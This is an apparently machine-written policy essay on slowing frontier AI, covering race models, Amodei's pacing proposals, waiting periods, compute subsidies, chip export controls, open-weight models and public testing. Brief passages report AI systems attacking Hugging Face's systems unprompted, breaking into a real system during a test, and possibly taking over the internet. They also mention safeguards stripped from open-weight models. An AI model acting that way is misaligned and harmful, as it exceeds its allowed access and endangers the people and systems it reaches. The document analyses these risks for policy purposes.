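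Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how a common rule could affect the speed and risk of AI development. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the share of compute that all three could spend on making models more capable, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

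The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The common rule is also drastic, because by Gan's formula, stretching the period to 69 months would mean cutting the share of compute spent on this research from 50 percent to about 0.06 percent, which is close to a pause. Cutting the share to 25 percent would stretch the period only to about 22 months, because the companies keep adding chips.

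### From the July letter to a draft law

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number later reached 1,386. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

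The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the modesty of the request helps explain how people from competing companies could all sign it. One signatory, Meta's Shengjia Zhao, added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

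Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

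The essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call, and that Hassabis did so more cautiously. The White House pushed back. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

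On 29 September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

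*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law under which companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary, secret decisions. Amodei still rejects a general pause.

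These duties would begin much earlier than California's, which let a developer use a new model for weeks before telling the state anything about it. Passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Amodei also wants states to stay free to go further in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity.

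### A wait before one model helps build the next

The most original part of Amodei's outline is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

A 60-day wait usually sets a company back by less than 60 days, because its staff can keep working with the older model. If the new model would double the speed of research, 60 days of work with the older model would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the company loses only 30 days, though it loses time again with each new generation.

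The AI Futures Project estimates that the rule, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. If that wait lasted through the whole period of rapid progress, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

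These figures are uncertain, and probably too high for the legal waiting period. They assume the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of improvements that are each too small to qualify. To count their combined effect, the law would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.

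The waiting period also restricts only one use of a model. A company could still sell the model, or let its staff use it for other work, from the first day. If the model was unexpectedly good at hacking, the waiting period would not keep it from customers, and the public would depend for protection on the testing rules and the government's power to block a release.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely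 more than a few months apart.

Anthropic postponed one large training run but continued its other research, and its researchers can apply what they learn in the meantime to the run when it starts. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Two to three days is a small delay if the aim is to slow AI down. That matters less if the aim is security, because thieves can't steal a model that doesn't exist yet, and six weeks is long enough to fix some known weaknesses. Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree partly because they have different aims in mind.

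### The proposed ban

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not passed, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

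A ban on a capability is hard to obey when nobody can forecast capabilities, because a developer might learn only after training a system that it is illegal. The list of precursor traits is a way to set the limit earlier. But a longer list covers more existing models, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. A pause on development is much easier to obey, because a company always knows whether it is training a model. But a pause also stops models that would have been harmless.

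The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Under its proposal, if China refused, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without falling behind.

### What the time is good for

Delays before and after training address unforeseen skills differently. During a delay before training, a company can improve its security and study its existing models. Amodei argues that this is far more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries people. His argument is convincing for problems that today's models already have, but studying those models cannot reveal a skill that will first appear in the next one.

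After training, testers can examine the model itself. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes pauses that would begin only after somebody had found a danger. Amodei's waiting period would start automatically for any much stronger model, so it is better suited to skills that nobody has thought to test for.

Recent cases give a rough idea of how long a wait would need to be. Two benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits appeared within about six weeks of its announcement, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would have left time to use them. Repairs take longer, as with the backlog of unpatched flaws in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had evidence in its own records that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system during a test, but took about seven months to discover it, which is longer than any of the proposed waits.

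Extra time therefore helps only if people use it to look in new places. The same is true in Gan's mathematical model, which assumes that each year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent, a figure fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgement rather than to data. Without that reduction, slowing down can increase the risk, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. A law that imposed a wait should also specify what has to happen during it, such as an open-ended search by outside testers who did not design the company's own tests.

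### Whose interests a slowdown serves

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggests that the companies may want rules that protect their market position and keep out new competitors.

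Bueno de Mesquita offers a different explanation, that a company might sincerely want rules because they would free it from having to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company can have both motives, and outsiders can't measure either, so it is more useful to look at the rules themselves. A waiting period that applies only to models well beyond the current best would hardly affect a small newcomer. Compulsory audits and evaluators could heavily burden a newcomer, so lawmakers should limit them to companies that train the most capable models.

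Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also objects to comparing evaluators with bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The payoff table supports his objection, since both companies still rush when there is no penalty for breaking a promise. Amodei's November outline partly answers the objection because it would let the government block models, but no such law exists yet.

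Others object that Anthropic warns of the danger while helping to create it. Amodei replies that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that a company could set the same example from second place, and Amodei partly admits this. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

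Amodei's account of how good practices spread is believable for practices that demand little of a company, such as publishing a risk report. It is much less believable for slowing down, because a rival that also slows down gives up the advantage it would gain by continuing. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause alone, partly because competitors were still advancing. Investors also did not treat the November measures as a great sacrifice. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

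### Rivals abroad

The most politically powerful objection is that a slowdown in the United States would let China catch up. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days, and this delayed the most capable systems by the estimated 3.5 to 5 months, the rule could erase about 30% to 80% of that lead.

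An essay in Lawfare replies that the race has no finish line and that competitors copy, distil and reverse-engineer the best models, so racing ahead often speeds them up too. By the same logic, an American slowdown would also slow the companies that copy American models. This reply is fair while Chinese developers are behind, but it gets weaker as they catch up, because they would then have less need to copy anyone.

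Amodei thinks the United States has room for a moderate slowdown if it keeps its controls on chip exports, and he wants to seek coordination with China at the same time. Lifland considers this far too optimistic. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than any American lead would allow, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

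The disagreement is mainly about how long it would take to make powerful AI safe. A delay of two or three months would improve testing for unforeseen skills and use up only part of the US lead over China, so the United States could reasonably adopt one without waiting for China. A slowdown lasting years would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides were complying. So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could carry a warning about a dangerous new skill but doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

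## Industrial policy: compute, subsidies and public testing capacity

Industrial policy also lets a government influence AI development without ordering companies to test, report or wait. It uses subsidies, government purchasing, public investment and trade controls to change what companies can afford and whom they depend on. Regulators can require a test for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, only if somebody has thought of that skill. Changing the price of chips affects every skill a model might acquire, including ones nobody has imagined, but it affects useful skills as much as dangerous ones.

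It is not obvious whether industrial policy should raise or lower the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model of companies racing to develop AI to examine how that price affects how safely they build it.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Each company in the model buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). These produce a level of performance p and a level of safety s:

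p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

A and B describe how good the company is at each kind of work, while α and β describe how fast safety and performance improve with more compute. The important number is θ, which describes how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If θ is zero, a stronger system is no harder to make safe. θ could be negative in a market like self-driving cars, where customers want both safety and performance.

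A company's chance of winning the race is its share of all the companies' total performance. Its safety level s is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance that it doesn't. The winner collects a prize, but a disaster wipes out the prize and imposes a loss on every company. In the basic version any company can cause a disaster, so two companies at 90 percent each give an 81 percent chance of a safe outcome. In another version only the winner can cause a disaster.

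When the companies are identical, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if, and only if, θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose the price halves and a company buys twice as much compute for both purposes. The extra safety work multiplies s by 2^α, but the extra performance multiplies it by 2^(−θβ). The combined effect is 2^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ exceeds α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, a company that starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster ends up here:

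| θ | Change in the odds of safety | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1.41 | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 91.5% |
| 1 | × 1.00 | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 88.3% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 86.4% |

Real companies would also adjust the split in response to each other. Jensen and colleagues could not solve that problem with algebra, so they had a computer recalculate each company's best choice until no company wanted to change. Each of their claims held at all of the many settings they checked, but could fail at one they didn't try.

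A tax would be the most direct way to make compute more expensive. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that this would raise the cost of every productive use of computing, and quotes a Brookings study that compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Taxing only the largest training runs would mostly avoid that objection, but it would still be risky, because if θ is low, more expensive compute makes AI more dangerous.

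### Which company to subsidise

A government could also make compute cheaper for only one company. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 100%. The rivals can no longer compete, so the subsidised company stops worrying about them and spends its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, because it speeds up the race without ending it.

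This result holds only if the company wants nothing except to win. If it also wants powerful AI as soon as possible for its own sake, it will use some of the cheap compute to build it faster, and safety will no longer approach certainty. A government that followed the advice would also create a monopoly, leaving only one team to look for unexpected capabilities.

Suppose a moderate subsidy, such as half-price compute, can go to either of two companies, one of which is better at turning compute into performance. When safety gets much harder as performance rises (high θ), subsidizing the stronger company is better than subsidizing the weaker one, because a company with a comfortable lead can be more cautious. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is better still. When θ is low and any company can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the weaker company, since a wider gap would push it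 to cut corners on safety.

Helping the most cautious company is often not the safest policy when companies differ in how much they fear a disaster. A reckless company that falls behind will cut corners to catch up, while a cautious one won't cut many, so giving the reckless company a lead can make the whole race safer. Helping the cautious company is safest when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is far too optimistic about how easy safety is. Governments should not rush to favor reckless companies, because every company would then have a reason to look reckless, and in the model the government already knows which ones are.

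### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. The paper cites, as a hopeful sign, a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size. But that study concerns how well developers can train a model to behave, not how well they can find out what it can do. θ is probably higher for unforeseen skills, because a more capable model has more skills to search for and soon outgrows the tests, as Mythos Preview did.

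The companies in the model also know their own risks. A real developer that hasn't discovered that its AI system can attack a power grid can't set its safety budget to match. In the model's terms, it overestimates A, and all its rivals may be making the same mistake. The formulas also have safety changing smoothly with compute, so they can't represent a skill that appears abruptly.

In the model, companies buy only compute, though in practice they also need data and researchers, and can copy a rival through distillation. The model also leaves out companies entering or leaving the race, and it includes only the companies' losses, not the public's. In addition, a government that provides cheap compute can't easily see whether a company uses it for safety.

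Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model of the race has a critical number of companies, also found that extra resources can make development safer or more dangerous. In two quite different models, then, the effect depends on values nobody knows, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that cheap compute is safe or that scarce compute is safe.

### Chip export controls

In August 2022 the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act to support domestic chip manufacturing, and a few months later it restricted China's access to advanced chips (Phenomenal World, 2025). The act should eventually make compute more plentiful for American companies. Under the restrictions, Chinese companies can still train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost. The software for those chips is also buggy and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the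 West on compute*.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, runs the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or about 12 percent at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, used the heat those units could remove to calculate how much power the computers could draw, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales.

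China's lack of computing power comes from a shortage of chips, not of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of all China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a lack of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow over that period.

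The gap also depends on American policy staying as it is. If the United States sold China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Chinese companies have also been able to get round the controls by renting American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department restricted this in November with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply foreign data centres that provide significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets reporting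 requirements.

Data centres that serve customers from the embargoed countries must identify who is using the chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). So far the government collects this information to find Chinese customers. Senators have proposed tracking the chips themselves. Either measure could also help with safety, because a regulator that knows who is using large amounts of compute can check what developers report about their training runs.

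Export controls can both help and hurt AI safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, they widen the gap between two competitors, which eases the pressure on the leader if θ is fairly high. But the leading American companies still feel pressure from each other, however far behind China is, and the companies restricted by the controls have more reason to skimp on safety and to copy.

### Models that anyone can download

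The controls have not kept dangerous skills rare for long. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier. In May, its researchers had expected a comparable model to take at least six more months, but it took about four. Zhipu published its model's weights, and the committees say anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute can strip out the safeguards.

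The comparison comes from a competitor that the report doesn't name, so it deserves some caution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, concluded more narrowly that this model was the most capable at hacking among those whose weights anyone could download.

Open weights limit what any national rule can achieve. A regulator might fine a foreign developer, but it can't recall copies of its model, and criminals can use them even without a safety report. Licensing American models before release would do nothing about a Chinese model with the same capabilities.

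Ordinary companies like Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimates that replacing one could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

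Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have companies list the AI components in their products. These measures could reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws, but they wouldn't stop hackers, who aren't bound by federal contract rules.

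The committees also want a national effort to build American open models. This would give companies an alternative, but nobody could withdraw an American open model either if users found a dangerous skill in it. A sensible compromise would be to publicly fund open models that stay well behind the frontier, so that testers can first study closed models of similar strength.

### National strength or safety?

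The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that this kind of policy mostly serves national prowess and the companies that represent it. Once governments treat AI as a contest between countries, companies can present any call for accountability as harmful to the national interest. These companies become too big and too strategically important to fail.

The November chip rule supports this criticism. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia is exempt from the new licence requirement for that country because of where it is headquartered, regardless of its safety record. In return, the government asks only for reports on the transactions. The committees' report likewise treats American dependence on Chinese models as a problem that American models would solve.

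A policy can serve national rivalry and reduce a danger at the same time. Keeping chips from a hostile army is in some sense a safety measure, and the lead it protects could let a cautious government slow AI development. But nothing obliges the government to do so. It could attach conditions to the policy, for example by exempting only companies that let outsiders test their models before using them internally.

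### Paying for safety work

A more targeted policy would make only safety work cheaper. This avoids much of the uncertainty about θ, because companies would get more safety for their money without also getting cheaper performance. They might race a little harder, since winning is worth more when disaster is less likely, but the direct effect on safety should usually be larger.

The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel argue that tax policy could become a powerful tool for safer AI, in an article summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). They complain that companies spend heavily on capabilities and little on safety, and that some of the safety spending is for show. A tax break might well encourage more spending of that kind. Training a model to follow instructions better makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could describe this commercial work as safety research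 to earn the credit.

Penalties are an alternative to subsidies. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier model by Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development could both reduce risk, but only the taxes could go too far and hold back useful innovation. A more serious problem is that penalties give companies another reason not to look for unforeseen capabilities.

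Governments would do better to pay for discoveries. They could reward outside testers who find a dangerous skill that the developer's own tests missed, much as Anthropic pays people who get around its classifiers. They could also give evaluators free compute to use on whatever model worries them. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheap compute in return for a promised level of safety. Checking that promise would also require good testing.

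Governments are also customers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects government and business buyers to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is. A defence ministry could refuse to buy a model unless outsiders had tested that exact version and could publish the results. But CNAS warns that developers may earn money indirectly by using models in their own work, where governments can see less. A purchasing rule does not cover a model that nobody sells, unless the contract also covers how the seller uses its other models. Governments can also use purchasing for political ends, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

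### Testers on the public payroll

Nearly every proposal so far needs someone outside the companies who can test frontier models. The two best-known public bodies are AISI in Britain and CAISI, part of NIST, in the United States. Funding them is an unusually good way to prepare for unforeseen capabilities, because their testers and computers can switch from hacking to biology in a week.

More funding would let AISI run more attempts per test and so get better evidence. When it tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on a simulated network, the newer one did better, but ten attempts with each were too few to rule out luck. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance. At its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, a single test would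 use up to 4.2 billion tokens per checkpoint.

Open models are a natural starting point for public testing because anyone can download them, so testers don't need the developer's permission or access to its offices. Testers can also train the models further to see what criminals might do with them. The committees warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and they want the government to test these models systematically.

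Budgets have lagged behind these duties, as with the American order on early access and the EU's small evaluation unit. A public tester also needs some independence from the rest of the government. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". An institute inside that department may find it hard to announce that the country's best-selling model is dangerous. Fixed funding for several years and a legal right to publish its findings would help.

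### Preparing for skills nobody predicted

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for much more effort on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they think training models to behave and keeping them from spreading won't be enough. Zhipu's model is good evidence that highly capable models will stay widely available.

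Of everything a government can buy, resilience depends least on forecasts of AI capabilities. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer from hackers, whether or not they use AI, and from floods. This protection doesn't require knowing which model will acquire which skill, or when. Forecasts still help in choosing which systems to protect first, but a wrong guess wastes less because most of the protection is useful anyway.

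The argument also rests on Kapoor and colleagues' view that how fast AI transforms society will be limited more by how slowly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without behaving like a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this view appeals to people partly because they want it to be true, and that it understates how much superintelligent AI could change.

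Slow organisations are themselves a problem when AI models develop unforeseen skills. A hacker can use a new model the day it appears, without a committee's approval. The defenders are hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers, whom Kapoor and colleagues expect to adapt slowly. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws supports this expectation. In South Korea, an attacker broke into several large financial institutions within days in September and October, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the committees cite. It is unclear whether the attacker could have done this without AI, but the institutions had very little time to learn from each other.

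Building resilience takes time, which staged release, export controls and waiting periods can provide. Five months is long enough to patch a well-run company's servers but far too short to replace the control systems of a country's waterworks. It makes sense to start the slow repairs now, before anyone knows which model will make them urgent.

Relying on resilience is hardest to justify where a first failure could be enormous. A bank can restore its records from a backup, but in an engineered pandemic many people could die before a vaccine arrived, even if their country had prepared with better ventilation, stocks of masks and faster vaccine production. Countries should make those preparations, but governments still have to try to find capabilities that could lead to harm on this scale before the public can use the model.
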